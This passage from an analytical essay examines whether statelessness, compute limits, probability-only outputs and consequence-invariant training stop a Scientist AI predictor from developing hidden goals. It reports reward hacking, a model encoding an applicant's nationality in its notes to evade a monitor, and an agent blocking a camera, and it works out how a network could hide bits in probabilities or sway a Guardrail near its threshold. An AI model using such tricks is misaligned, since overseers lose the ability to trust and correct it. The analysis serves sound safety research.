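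Engineers can inspect queries and training records much more easily than they can interpret weights, so they could close some of these channels. But doing so would make the system less useful, because the research cycle that the 2025 paper proposes depends on carrying information forward. The system helps scientists choose an experiment, they add the results to the data, and the cycle begins again.

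### Searching afresh for every query

Statelessness might still prevent one kind of hidden agency through its effect on training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network with memory has more time to compute because it can store intermediate results and return to them, while a network without memory has to finish before it gives its answer. They expect this limit to implicitly penalize slow algorithms, including inner optimizers.

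Suppose an inner optimizer needs 1,000 units of computation to find a plan and another 10 to apply it to each query. With memory, it could find the plan once and use 2,000 units on 100 queries, or 20 per query. Without memory, it would have to find the plan again each time, using 1,010 units per query. A network limited to 500 units per query could not do this, so training would have to find some other way of answering. The limit would then have prevented the optimizer rather than masked it. This effect depends on the network being stateless during training as well as at inference.

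Hubinger and colleagues present this argument as a hypothesis and do not test it experimentally. They also identify pressures in the opposite direction. Search is more useful when a system faces a wide variety of tasks, and a system that must model people may learn to reason about goals and reuse that ability for goals of its own. Both conditions apply to a general-purpose predictor that must explain human behaviour.

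The weights can also store the results of a search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a time penalty to shift work from the trained network to the training process, which can compute useful rules in advance. This makes an inner optimizer less likely, but the rules can still favour an outcome, as the three rules for the counter do. The argument is therefore stronger against internal search for a plan than against hidden agency in general.

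It also has little force if each query comes with plenty of computation. The chess network that searches through moves starts from nothing at every position and still looks several moves ahead, because it has enough computation for each one. If the inference network in the earlier example could use 2,000 units per query, it could find the whole plan again every time with nearly half of them left.

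## Compute bounds and the planning that fits inside them

A network that must find a new plan for every query needs a large enough compute budget to do so. A compute bound can limit the network's size (its number of weights), its training, or the operations it performs before answering a query. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a larger size means more operations per query, because the network uses most of its weights once for every token it reads. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, so even a small one can compute for a long time.

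In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues note that the inference network only approximates the ideal calculation, so it is always limited by its size, training time or time to answer. If it also worked out a long-term plan for taking control, it would have less computation for its predictions, and some of them would get worse. Training favours networks that predict well, so it should tend to remove the plan. Bengio and colleagues offer this argument alongside a separate one about the prior's penalty on theories with hidden agendas, and say the threat needs more research. If they are right, a compute bound prevents hidden planning because training removes the plan.

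Their paper also describes how limited computation could affect which theories the system relies on. The inference network helps to judge how well each theory fits the data. If a theory needs more computation than the network has, the network will underestimate its fit, and the theory will lose weight. The equations of quantum physics predict the behaviour of very small systems well but take too much computation to use for large molecules, so the system would come to rely on chemistry there and on biology for larger systems still.

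This makes it plausible that limited computation affects what a network learns. But such limits favour methods of prediction that need little computation, and for predicting people, that often means assuming they have goals. Predicting that a shopkeeper will open at nine because she wants customers takes much less computation than modelling her nervous system. Tight limits would therefore favour networks that represent goals, although representing someone else's goal is different from having one.

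### A penalty that fades as budgets grow

The strength of the pressure depends on how much a plan costs compared with everything else the network does. Suppose that a hidden plan takes 10^12 operations on every query and contributes nothing to the answer. Suppose also that the network's error falls as its computation per query, C, rises, according to

error = k × C^(−0.3)

where k is a constant. Both assumptions are for illustration only. The plan leaves C − 10^12 operations for prediction, so it multiplies the error by

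(1 − 10^12 / C)^(−0.3)

With a budget of 10^13 operations, the plan takes a tenth of the network's computation and raises its error by about 3 per cent. With 10^16 operations, it raises the error by about 0.003 per cent.

The last column of the table shows how hard this difference would be to notice, measured as the number of questions per network at which the difference would equal one standard error, which is still weak evidence. It assumes that a tester gives separate sets of questions to two networks, one with the plan and one without, and that the standard deviation of the error on a single question is about as large as the average error.

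| Operations per query | Error compared with 10^13 operations | Rise in error due to the plan | Questions needed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 | 3.2% | 1,900 |
| 10^14 | 0.50 | 0.30% | 220,000 |
| 10^15 | 0.25 | 0.030% | 22 million |
| 10^16 | 0.13 | 0.0030% | 2.2 billion |

A tester who gave both networks the same questions would need fewer of them. Training also differs from a test in that a tiny but consistent penalty could add up over many steps, because gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error. However, it estimates that direction from small random samples of the data, and noise or changes that improve accuracy more can outweigh a very weak penalty.

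Bengio and colleagues claim that Scientist AI becomes both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. A network that reached this solution would have no freedom to favour one outcome over another.

The difficulty arises at intermediate budgets. As the budget in the example grows from 10^13 to 10^16 operations, the network's error falls by a factor of 8, while the extra error caused by the plan falls by a factor of about 8,500 in absolute terms. The pressure against planning therefore weakens much faster than the predictions improve. At 10^16 operations the network still makes an eighth of its original errors, and a hidden goal could influence some of them while adding almost no error.

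The 2025 paper suggests allowing for remaining errors by estimating a confidence interval around each prediction and making the Guardrail more cautious when the interval is wide. This would help against a deviation that the interval covers, but less so if the network were accurate on the queries used to estimate the interval and biased on a few others.

The example's result depends on its assumptions, some of which favour Bengio's argument more than others. The plan might need more computation as systems improve, for instance because it has to deceive people who use equally powerful AI systems to check the answers. If it always took a tenth of the budget, the penalty would stay at about 3 per cent however large the network became. If the computation it needed grew with the square root of the budget, the penalty would still fall, but only to about 0.1 per cent at 10^16 operations.

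Other changes would weaken the pressure even for a small network. A network that can vary its effort might run the plan on only one query in a thousand, which would reduce the average penalty at 10^13 operations from 3 per cent to 0.003 per cent. The plan might also share computation with the predictions. A network that already forecasts how regulators will react to a report has done much of the computation needed to choose one they would accept. If 95 per cent of the plan's operations were also useful for prediction, the penalty at 10^13 operations would be about 0.15 per cent.

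Finally, the network might not need to plan. The three rules that kept the counter near 50 take only a few operations, so pressure to compute less would hardly affect them.

### Short programs and fast programs

In the 2025 argument, limits on size, training and time all create the same pressure. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to think these limits push in different directions. They illustrate the effect of size with a network that must produce a path through one long, complicated maze. It could store every turn or a general procedure for searching mazes. The search procedure is much shorter, so a training method biased toward short descriptions might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

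In a hypothetical maze with a million squares and a path of 10,000 two-way turns, storing the path takes 10,000 bits, while a search procedure might fit in 2,000. But the search may have to visit most of the squares, whereas the stored path needs only one lookup per turn. The search is therefore better under a tight size limit, and the stored path is better under a tight time limit.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training will produce internal search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining possibilities. Training has P bits to spend on preparing a network for N different situations, each of which needs its own solution. Building an internal search that contributes x bits costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into stored solutions. Each situation then receives a total of

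(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training finds the value of x that maximizes this total. Stored solutions become less valuable as N grows, because training is spread over more situations. Search keeps its full value, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it meets.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f(x). If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the best total for a network that faces 10 situations is about 1,000 bits per situation, of which 5 come from search. With 100 situations, the best total is 125 bits per situation, of which 50 come from search. With 200 or more situations, all the bits come from search.

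In the same model, suppose there are 100 situations and developers cap the work per query so that search can contribute at most 5 bits. The total falls from 125 to about 105 bits, nearly all of it from stored solutions. If they instead cut the training budget from 10,000 to 2,500 bits, the total falls to 50 bits, all of it from search. In this example, limiting work per query discourages search and reduces performance modestly, while limiting training reduces performance more and makes the network depend entirely on search.

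Relying on these numbers would be a mistake, since Hubinger and colleagues call their own formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also give a reason why small networks might be safer after all. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may be of little use until most of its parts are in place. Training may never reach one, even if it would perform well once complete. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, so training them is more likely to produce a search procedure.

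Their most optimistic suggestion is that the smallest possible circuit that solves a problem, or the one with the fewest sequential steps, could not be an inner optimizer. They call this conjecture speculative, and ordinary training does not find such circuits.

The arguments about pressure and compression can both be right, because pressure discourages plans that don't improve the predictions, while compression encourages search that does. A small, general-purpose predictor could therefore have little capacity for a separate scheme and still learn to search, and its safety would then depend on what the search was for.

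### How much fits into one pass

A single query is limited by more than its total number of operations. Some calculations have to happen in order because each step needs the result of the one before, and running more operations in parallel doesn't shorten them. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure this limit for neural networks. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each, and define its depth as the length of the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because a circuit can add them in pairs.

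Opaque serial depth is the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. A language model that writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought produces one token at a time and reads each one back. If people can understand those tokens, the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of the single pass that produces one token, however long the reasoning becomes. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the smallest model's input adds only 8 to its bound.

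Complexity theory suggests that limited depth restricts planning. Earlier work showed that transformers of fixed depth have strong limits on what they can solve without a chain of thought. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits of reasonable size also can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Under the same conjectures, they can't solve planning in Markov decision processes, the formal setting in which a memoryless system can act optimally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

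These results describe how the necessary depth grows with problem size, but they don't identify a particular plan that is too long for a network with a depth of 11,662. Short plans need little depth. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players, means considering about 1.5 million positions. A circuit could evaluate all of them at the same time and then find the best move at each level by comparing pairs, which takes six rounds per level and 24 in total. Looking eight moves ahead would take only 48 rounds but would require evaluating about 2.3 trillion positions. The number of operations therefore limits this kind of exhaustive search before depth does.

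If a plan has hundreds of steps, each depending on how people responded to the last, no network could examine every possibility at once, and a shallow network could not work through them in order. The shallow network would have to learn good shortcuts in training. Limited depth and limited operations together therefore restrict long plans more than short ones.

The measurement also depends on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule. A network's intermediate text counts as readable only if the network first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if its developers haven't since added new symbols or turned the text into a code for something else. Ordinary later training doesn't affect the result, even if it makes the text hard to follow. The rule lets developers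 work out the depth before they train the network, from its architecture and their training plans. This makes it one of the few limits on hidden computation that an auditor could check in advance.

By this measure, depth has grown slowly in openly available models and mostly follows the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A stable depth means only that the length of unreadable calculations has grown little. Ability can still grow a lot, as it has over that period. Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of what models can do without written reasoning.

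Changes in architecture could end this stability. In a recurrent network, opaque depth grows with the length of the text as well as the number of layers. Some proposed designs pass unreadable internal states forward through an entire document, which could increase opaque depth much further. Estimates can also depend on whether intermediate information is judged readable. DiffusionGemma is a language model that repeatedly refines a draft, whereas most models write one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds is unreadable, and at 1.1 times if people can read it.

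If a network has a persistent memory that people can't interpret, its opaque depth has no limit, because the contents of the memory could come from a calculation of any length. Statelessness therefore helps make a compute bound effective. Without it, a network could spread a long plan over any number of queries and stay within the bound on each one.

The Explainer relaxes the limit on computation more visibly. Suppose it proposes 20 sets of ten statements for one query. For each set, the inference network judges the statements in order, taking account of the earlier ones, and then answers the query. This takes 220 calls to the network, up to 11 of them in sequence, so the system has far more computation and depth than a single call provides. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe averaging over several sets but don't fix a number.

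Only text passes from one call to the next, consisting of the statements and whether the network judged each to be true. A plan that needed several calls would have to be carried in that text, where a person might notice it. A network trying to hide information could still do so through its choice of words, and Sheffield and colleagues single out learning to do this as an especially worrying skill. It is also unclear whether the Explainer's statements would count as readable under their rule. That would depend on how the Explainer first learns to write, since Bengio and colleagues do not start from an existing language model. They also accept that the network could have beliefs that no statement expresses.

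### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have looked inside trained networks to see how much planning fits inside them. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network alone, which suggests a move in a single pass. The paper uses tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering future moves. If the network relied only on the appearance of the current position, information about later moves should have little effect on its answers.

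Researchers changed a chess network's internal activity for one part of the board at a time and measured how its choice of next move changed. The squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large influence on that choice. Switching off a single connection that carries information between squares also had an outsized effect on the network's preference for the correct move. The network therefore used information about future moves to choose its next move, and that information did not merely correlate with the choice.

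Cruz (2025) extended these tests in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considered several possible lines of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions, which suggests that it combines look-ahead with simpler rules.

This makes Leela something like a mixture of the two imaginary chess networks, one that recognises patterns and one that searches. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compared alternatives, which is what they would call search. Cruz's evidence makes it more likely that it does. Jenner and colleagues also had no precise account of the algorithm, and they warned that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They present the result as proof that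 complex algorithms can arise in a network that nobody trained specifically to demonstrate them.

The result still weakens the idea that a fixed amount of computation per query prevents planning. It doesn't show that the network has any goal beyond choosing a good move, and the network looks ahead only within the game in front of it. Because looking ahead improves its moves, Bengio's compute argument doesn't imply that training would remove this ability. That argument applies to planning that does not improve the answers, which none of these experiments tested.

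*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) later repeated the tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether the look-ahead mechanism had failed on them or was working normally but was overridden. It concluded, as its subtitle puts it, that learned priors override look-ahead. A network can apparently contain a working planning mechanism that doesn't determine what it does. This helps if other habits reliably override an unwanted plan, but an observer who sees only the moves could miss the mechanism completely.

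### Giving Sokoban agents time to think

Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban come closer to testing what happens when a compute limit loosens. The player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Researchers trained a recurrent network to play by rewarding it for good results, without giving it a planning algorithm. They then made the trained network stand still for a few steps at the start of a level. These thinking steps let it compute for longer before its first move.

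In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent, with a larger improvement on levels with long solutions. In levels where placing the first box too soon could block the others, the network without extra time typically pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early. Six thinking steps prevented the mistake. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found that up to five thinking steps also helped their version of the network solve more medium and hard levels, which were more difficult than its training levels.

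This is a constraint-lifting test because the researchers loosened a limit without changing the weights. It avoids a common flaw in such tests, since standing still doesn't give the network a new objective or a new way to act. The improvement must therefore come from something the network could already do. The limit on computation before the first move had masked part of its ability to plan, so testing it only at normal speed would have underestimated that ability.

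Performance fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps. An experimenter who tried only a very long pause would have underestimated the benefit, so a test of a compute bound should try several sizes of increase.

The network's training history suggests that stopping early would have done little to prevent planning in this case, because planning developed early. Most of the improvement from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until 200 million and then levelled off on hard levels, while on medium levels it slowly declined. The decline might mean that the network was replacing planning with stored habits, as Hubinger's account would predict for familiar tasks, but the measurements alone don't establish that.

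The extra time let the network plan better, but it did not reveal a hidden goal. The network was trying to solve the level either way, because its training had rewarded that. Scientist AI's training excludes such rewards, so the experiment can't show whether its inference network would learn to plan the same way. The plans also involved only a small grid of boxes with fixed rules, a much simpler problem than predicting and steering people.

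The Sokoban network could use its thinking steps only because it carried its internal state from one step to the next. A stateless inference network would gain nothing from a pause or from receiving the same question six times. It could use more time only if it had something to build on, such as the Explainer's statements, or a larger compute budget within a single query.

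## Output restrictions: how much choice a probability leaves

A network with enough computation to form a plan still needs a way to carry it out, and the inference network's only output is a number between 0 and 1. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training can prevent the network from using even that number to carry out a plan. Training has a single optimum, at which the network gives the correct probability for every query, so a network at that optimum can't choose a number for its effect on people.

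The argument works because the answer is a probability. When a language model explains a medical result, many different replies may be equally good, and the model could choose one for its effect on the reader without making an error. A question about the probability of liver damage has a single right answer, so training can compare each reply with it.

Bengio and colleagues identify one exception. The probability of Y given X is

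P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X is impossible, P(X) and P(X and Y) are both zero, so training would accept any number as their ratio. For example, no answer is correct if a question assumes that a trial had 200 patients and that 300 of them recovered. Very unlikely assumptions cause a milder version of the problem. If P(X) is one in a million and P(X and Y) is one in a hundred million, the correct answer is 0.01, but an error of one in a hundred million in P(X and Y) could change it to 0 or 0.02. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Guardrail reject queries whose assumptions are contradictory or extremely improbable. This should work for obvious contradictions, but less obvious ones in a long context would be harder to find.

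### Small errors near a threshold

A trained network only approximates the optimum, and the freedom this leaves depends on how people use its output. Suppose the Guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is 0.010 or more. The correct probability for one action is 0.012, and engineers tolerate errors of up to 0.005, so the network can report anything from 0.007 to 0.017. If it reports 0.008, an error of only 0.004, the Guardrail allows the action. The network's choice within the tolerated range therefore completely determines whether the action is blocked.

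The penalty in training would be small, because the expected logarithmic loss on this query would rise only from 0.0650 to 0.0659, or by about 1.3 per cent. A tester would need about 740 similar cases for the gap between the reported and actual rates of harm to equal one standard error.

An obvious remedy is to lower the threshold by a margin as large as the estimated error, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how to do this. Here the Guardrail would block any action with a reported probability of 0.005 or more. The network could report no less than 0.007 for the harmful action, so the Guardrail would block it.

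However, the network would now control decisions about safer actions. If the correct probability were 0.003, it could make the Guardrail allow the action by reporting 0.002 or block it by reporting 0.006. With the original threshold, the network controlled decisions for correct probabilities between about 0.005 and 0.015, and with the lower one it controls those between 0 and 0.010. The range is just as wide, but the network's errors now block safe actions, whereas previously they allowed harmful ones.

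That is an improvement when the aim is to avoid a specified harm. But a network can also steer the outcome by blocking plans. If a company proposes eight acceptable plans and the Guardrail blocks seven, the network has effectively chosen the eighth. Only a smaller error would narrow the range it controls.

The 2026 Guardrail compares log-odds, so even smaller errors can matter when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1 blocked an answer that raised the estimated probability of harm from 1 to 3 in 10,000. If the network reported 2.5 in 10,000 for release, an error of 0.00005, the log-odds would rise by only about 0.92 and the Guardrail would allow the answer. The network could get the same result by overstating the risk of withholding the answer, reporting 1.2 in 10,000 instead of 1. Engineers therefore need to set the tolerated error on the log-odds scale too.

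The number's precision also leaves room for choice. The 2026 paper gives every probability a fixed number of binary digits but does not specify how many. With 16 digits, about 655 different values lie between 0.007 and 0.017, so one acceptable answer could carry about nine bits of hidden information. A thousand such answers could carry about 1,200 characters of text to a reader who knew the code. Rounding to two decimal places would leave only 0.01 and 0.02, almost closing this channel. The choice between neighbouring rounded values could still carry one bit, though, which is enough to settle a yes-or-no decision.

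### Forecasts that make themselves true

In these examples, the network can influence a decision only by giving a wrong number, but some questions have more than one correct number. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The paper gives the example of a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

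Suppose the bank charges a low rate if the forecast probability of default is below 0.20 and a high rate otherwise. The borrower has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting at the low rate and a 35 per cent chance at the high rate. A forecast of 0.05 leads to the low rate and a forecast of 0.35 leads to the high rate, so either is correct once the bank acts on it. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which forecast to give, but the choice matters a great deal to the borrower.

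Such cases arise only when the forecast strongly influences the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a predictor stable if it is the best predictor for the world that results from using it. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable predictor if the forecast's influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The influence is too strong in the bank example, where moving the forecast from 0.19 to 0.20 makes the risk of default jump from 5 to 35 per cent.

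An incentive to steer can remain even when only one forecast is stable. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is about 0.611. But a forecast of 0.625 gives the lowest average squared error, because it makes the coin slightly more biased and so easier to predict. The unique-answer argument therefore holds only if the training objective rewards the correct probability rather than low error after people have seen the forecast.

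Retraining can sometimes settle on an answer that depends little on the predictor's own influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of what a model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, doesn't depend on the model. He proves that if the model is suitably constrained, retraining converges to the direction of this independent part, however strong the model's influence. This means the model's parameters end up in the right proportions but not necessarily at the right size, and a bank that compares a forecast with 0.20 needs both. The result is also about repeated retraining, so it doesn't determine which forecast a newly trained network should give.

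When several forecasts would each come true, even a system that only predicts could effectively choose among them. Drawing on earlier work about oracles by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, Bengio and colleagues recognised this problem in 2025 and proposed solving it by asking what would happen if the system deleted its answer before anyone saw it.

Suppose that without a forecast, the bank would charge a standard rate and the borrower would have a 12 per cent chance of defaulting. The hypothetical question then has one correct answer, 0.12. But if the bank received this number, it would charge the low rate and the risk would fall to 5 per cent, so the answer is correct only if nobody uses it. If the hypothetical contradicts the system's data, the question has no single correct answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether showing the answer would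 cause harm.

Their 2026 paper instead treats the release of an answer as an action whose effects the network must predict. The network estimates the risk of default separately for each number that the system might release. It should answer 0.05 for a release of 0.05, 0.05 for a release of 0.12, and 0.35 for a release of 0.35. Each of these questions has one correct answer, so the network has no choice to make. The Scaffold then uses its explicit criteria to choose between the two numbers that would come true, 0.05 and 0.35. It might choose the one with the lower predicted probability of a specified harm, which would be 0.05 if that harm is default.

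In the bank example, this arrangement is hard to subvert. To hide the option of 0.05, the network would have to estimate a risk of at least 0.20 at the low rate, an error of at least 0.15. The Scaffold is more vulnerable when two options are nearly equal. Suppose the bank instead offers debt advice to borrowers with a forecast of 0.20 or more. Those who receive it have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, and the others 30 per cent. No forecast matches the resulting risk, so the 2026 design allows the Scaffold to release the one with the smallest error.

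If forecasts come in steps of 0.01, a forecast of 0.20 would miss by 0.10 and one of 0.19 would miss by 0.11. The Scaffold should therefore release 0.20, and the borrower would receive advice. But if the network estimated the risk without advice as 0.28, the forecast of 0.19 would appear to miss by only 0.09. The Scaffold would release it, and the borrower would get no advice. An auditor could read the rule and find nothing wrong, because the mistake would be in the network's estimate.

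### What the Explainer adds

The system may also return the Explainer's statements with its answer, which would give it a much wider channel than a number alone. Choosing ten statements from a hundred relevant ones allows about 17 trillion selections, which could carry about 44 bits of information. There may be no single correct selection to train against. The inference network's judgments limit outright falsehoods, but a selection of true statements can still favour one conclusion, and text can persuade people in ways that a number can't.

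The Explainer's choices can also change the number. If the inference network's probabilities were perfectly consistent, any statement Z would lead to the same final answer, because

P(Y | X) = P(Z | X) × P(Y | X and Z) + P(not Z | X) × P(Y | X and not Z)

A real network will only be approximately consistent. Suppose it gives a 50 per cent chance that a compound blocks an enzyme, with a 30 per cent chance of liver damage if it does and 4 per cent if it doesn't, for an average of 17 per cent. It also gives a 50 per cent chance that a laboratory used a contaminated batch, with a 5 per cent chance that the compound damages the liver if so and 15 per cent if not, for an average of 10 per cent. An Explainer that preferred one statement could determine whether the answer exceeded a threshold of 15 per cent. Averaging over several sets of statements would help only if the Explainer proposed a balanced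 mixture. As the network became more accurate, the two averages would get closer and the Explainer would have less influence over the answer.

Even without the Explainer, a caller could get text from a network that returns only numbers. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that their predictor would keep the information that an ordinary language model uses to predict the next token. A caller could ask for the probability that the next token of a document belongs to one half of the vocabulary, choose a half at random according to that probability, and repeat the process on the chosen half until one token remains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 17 questions per token, or about 4,600 questions for a 200-word text. The result would be the network's prediction of what some author might write, and that author could have goals. Limiting the form of each answer therefore doesn't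 limit what a caller can assemble from thousands of them, unless the Scaffold also restricts the questions.

### Restricting outputs before or after training

An output restriction added after training can hide a model's goal but can't prevent the model from having one. The short-term plan in the 2025 paper comes close to this case, because it would adapt an existing language model to estimate risks and give short explanations. Fine-tuning would change the weights, but the model would already have learned to imitate people. If it had a preference, it could still act on it by choosing which probability to give when the estimate is near a threshold.

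Restricting a network's output to a probability throughout training also affects which networks training selects. Training compares each answer with a correct number, so it penalises large errors that would steer the reader. It never teaches the network to choose words for their effect on a reader. If the final layer produces a single number, the network cannot write sentences, and removing a filter later would not unlock that ability. This is a reason to expect the restriction to prevent some forms of hidden agency.

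Training selects much less strongly against small errors on important queries. Suppose one training query in 10,000 resembles the threshold example, and the network reports 0.008 where the correct probability is 0.012. Its average error over all queries would rise by less than one ten-millionth on the logarithmic measure. The 2026 design requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to safety-relevant queries. Even if this gave such cases ten times the weight, the increase would be less than one millionth. Restricting the output would therefore do little to discourage a preference that affected only these answers, and such a preference could still develop if anything else in training favoured it.

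In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing an existing language model, fine-tuned with the new objective and data, with a predictor trained that way from the beginning. Both would return only probabilities, so if the fine-tuned model's errors favoured particular outcomes more often, the output restriction could not explain the difference. The fine-tuned model's earlier training would be a likely cause.

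## Training that gives hidden goals no reward

Statelessness, compute bounds and output restrictions all leave some room for a network to form preferences, and whether it does depends largely on what training favours. The strongest case for prevention therefore rests on training that lets a network learn any skill that improves its predictions, but never rewards it for what happens in the world after people use those predictions.

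If developers reward a chess network whenever White wins after a coach has read its estimate, training will favour any trick that leads coaches to help White. If they instead reward only accurate estimates for games that ended long ago, such tricks earn no reward. The network might still acquire a preference for White by accident, and most of the argument is about how likely that is.

### Rewards that end early

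Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) had already tried to change a system's incentives without reducing its abilities. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a system called boxed myopic AI, in which a computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and the system chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode. Michael Cohen later co-wrote both Scientist AI papers.

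A capable reward-maximiser usually has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies its rewards. The boxed system has no such reason, because it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards it is trying to maximise. Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if the system became omniscient and knew exactly how to take over. The argument depends on the room being sealed, because if the operator could send a message out and receive a reply before the episode ended, influence outside the room could again increase the system's rewards.

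The paper proves that, in the long run, the system earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who occasionally takes over to demonstrate, and that it consults the mentor less and less often. But the algorithm would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative models of it, so nobody can run it. The algorithm's objective is known because it explicitly calculates which actions earn the most reward, but a neural network trained to approximate it might learn some other objective that led to the same behaviour during training.

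Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a similar idea on trained networks at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes one action so that a later one will earn a reward its designers didn't intend. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus its expected future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

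where γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", trains the agent on

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look far ahead, but must not use the actual results of the action.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for making the tests valid and correct, but not for making them thorough. Suppose that either kind of test earns 1 point, that code written for thorough tests earns 0.6 points on average, and that code written for trivial tests always earns 1. Ordinary training would favour trivial tests, because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA would ignore the second reward when training the model to write tests, so an overseer's approval of thorough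 tests could be enough to make the model favour them.

The trained models behaved much as this example suggests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every test had the same answer. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better code.

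The other two experiments had similar results. In the second, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected how the loan performed. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes in code, and MONA didn't. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world learned under ordinary training to block a camera to score twice, and MONA prevented this.

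These results are good evidence that changing what training rewards can change what a network learns, even if its abilities stay the same. But the language-model tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards, but the agent can still gain by manipulating the overseer's approval of its current action. They also note that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons that don't come from its reinforcement learning. In the programming example, both kinds of test earn exactly 1 point without the overseer's approval. Removing the reward for a plan means that training neither encourages nor discourages it, which is weaker than penalising it.

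Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step reward hacking could return if the overseer's approval depended on outcomes. A method that rewards only the current step can therefore fail if that reward indirectly reflects later results.

### Training without regard to consequences

The boxed system seeks rewards until the operator leaves, and a MONA agent seeks approval for its current action. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to remove even these incentives. Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a network for what happens in the world after people use its answers. This applies to the training objective, the weight-update rule, and the choice of which saved version to release. Developers can't reward a network even for preventing harm. That is the job of the Guardrail, whose criteria people can inspect.

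The network can still learn to predict the consequences of its own answers. If the evidence indicates that publishing a price forecast will move the market, training can penalise the network for predicting that it won't, but not because the published forecast moved the market in a direction the developers disliked.

A developer could break this rule without writing any reward into the code. Suppose a bank tries ten saved versions of a network for a month and keeps the one with the smallest forecast error. If some versions made borrowers more predictable, the bank would tend to select one of those. Choosing one of ten versions supplies only about 3.3 bits of selection. But if each winner became the starting point for the next ten, a year of monthly trials would supply about 40 bits, enough to pick out one possibility in a trillion.

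One way to follow the rule is to divide the training objective in two. The first part teaches the network to explain past data, and the second teaches it to use those explanations to predict the effects of its answers in deployment. Developers block the second part's error signal from changing the explanations, so the network can't, for example, change its explanation of how a drug works to make those effects easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal condition.

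### Swapping futures that look alike

The formal condition is a symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow. Nothing in the past makes heads more likely than tails, so we can pair every possible future in which the coin lands heads with an equally probable one in which it lands tails. If we swap the two labels everywhere, including in the queries, a network that only estimates probabilities should give the same answers, while one that favoured heads would give different ones.

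Bengio and colleagues allow any relabelling σ that leaves the past unchanged and gives every event the same prior probability as its relabelled version. They call a network Q consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling and every query it can answer,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

They prove that the ideal Bayesian answer has this property. They apply a related condition to training, which must treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike. If a training step turns Q into Q′ with some probability, it must turn σQ into σQ′ with the same probability.

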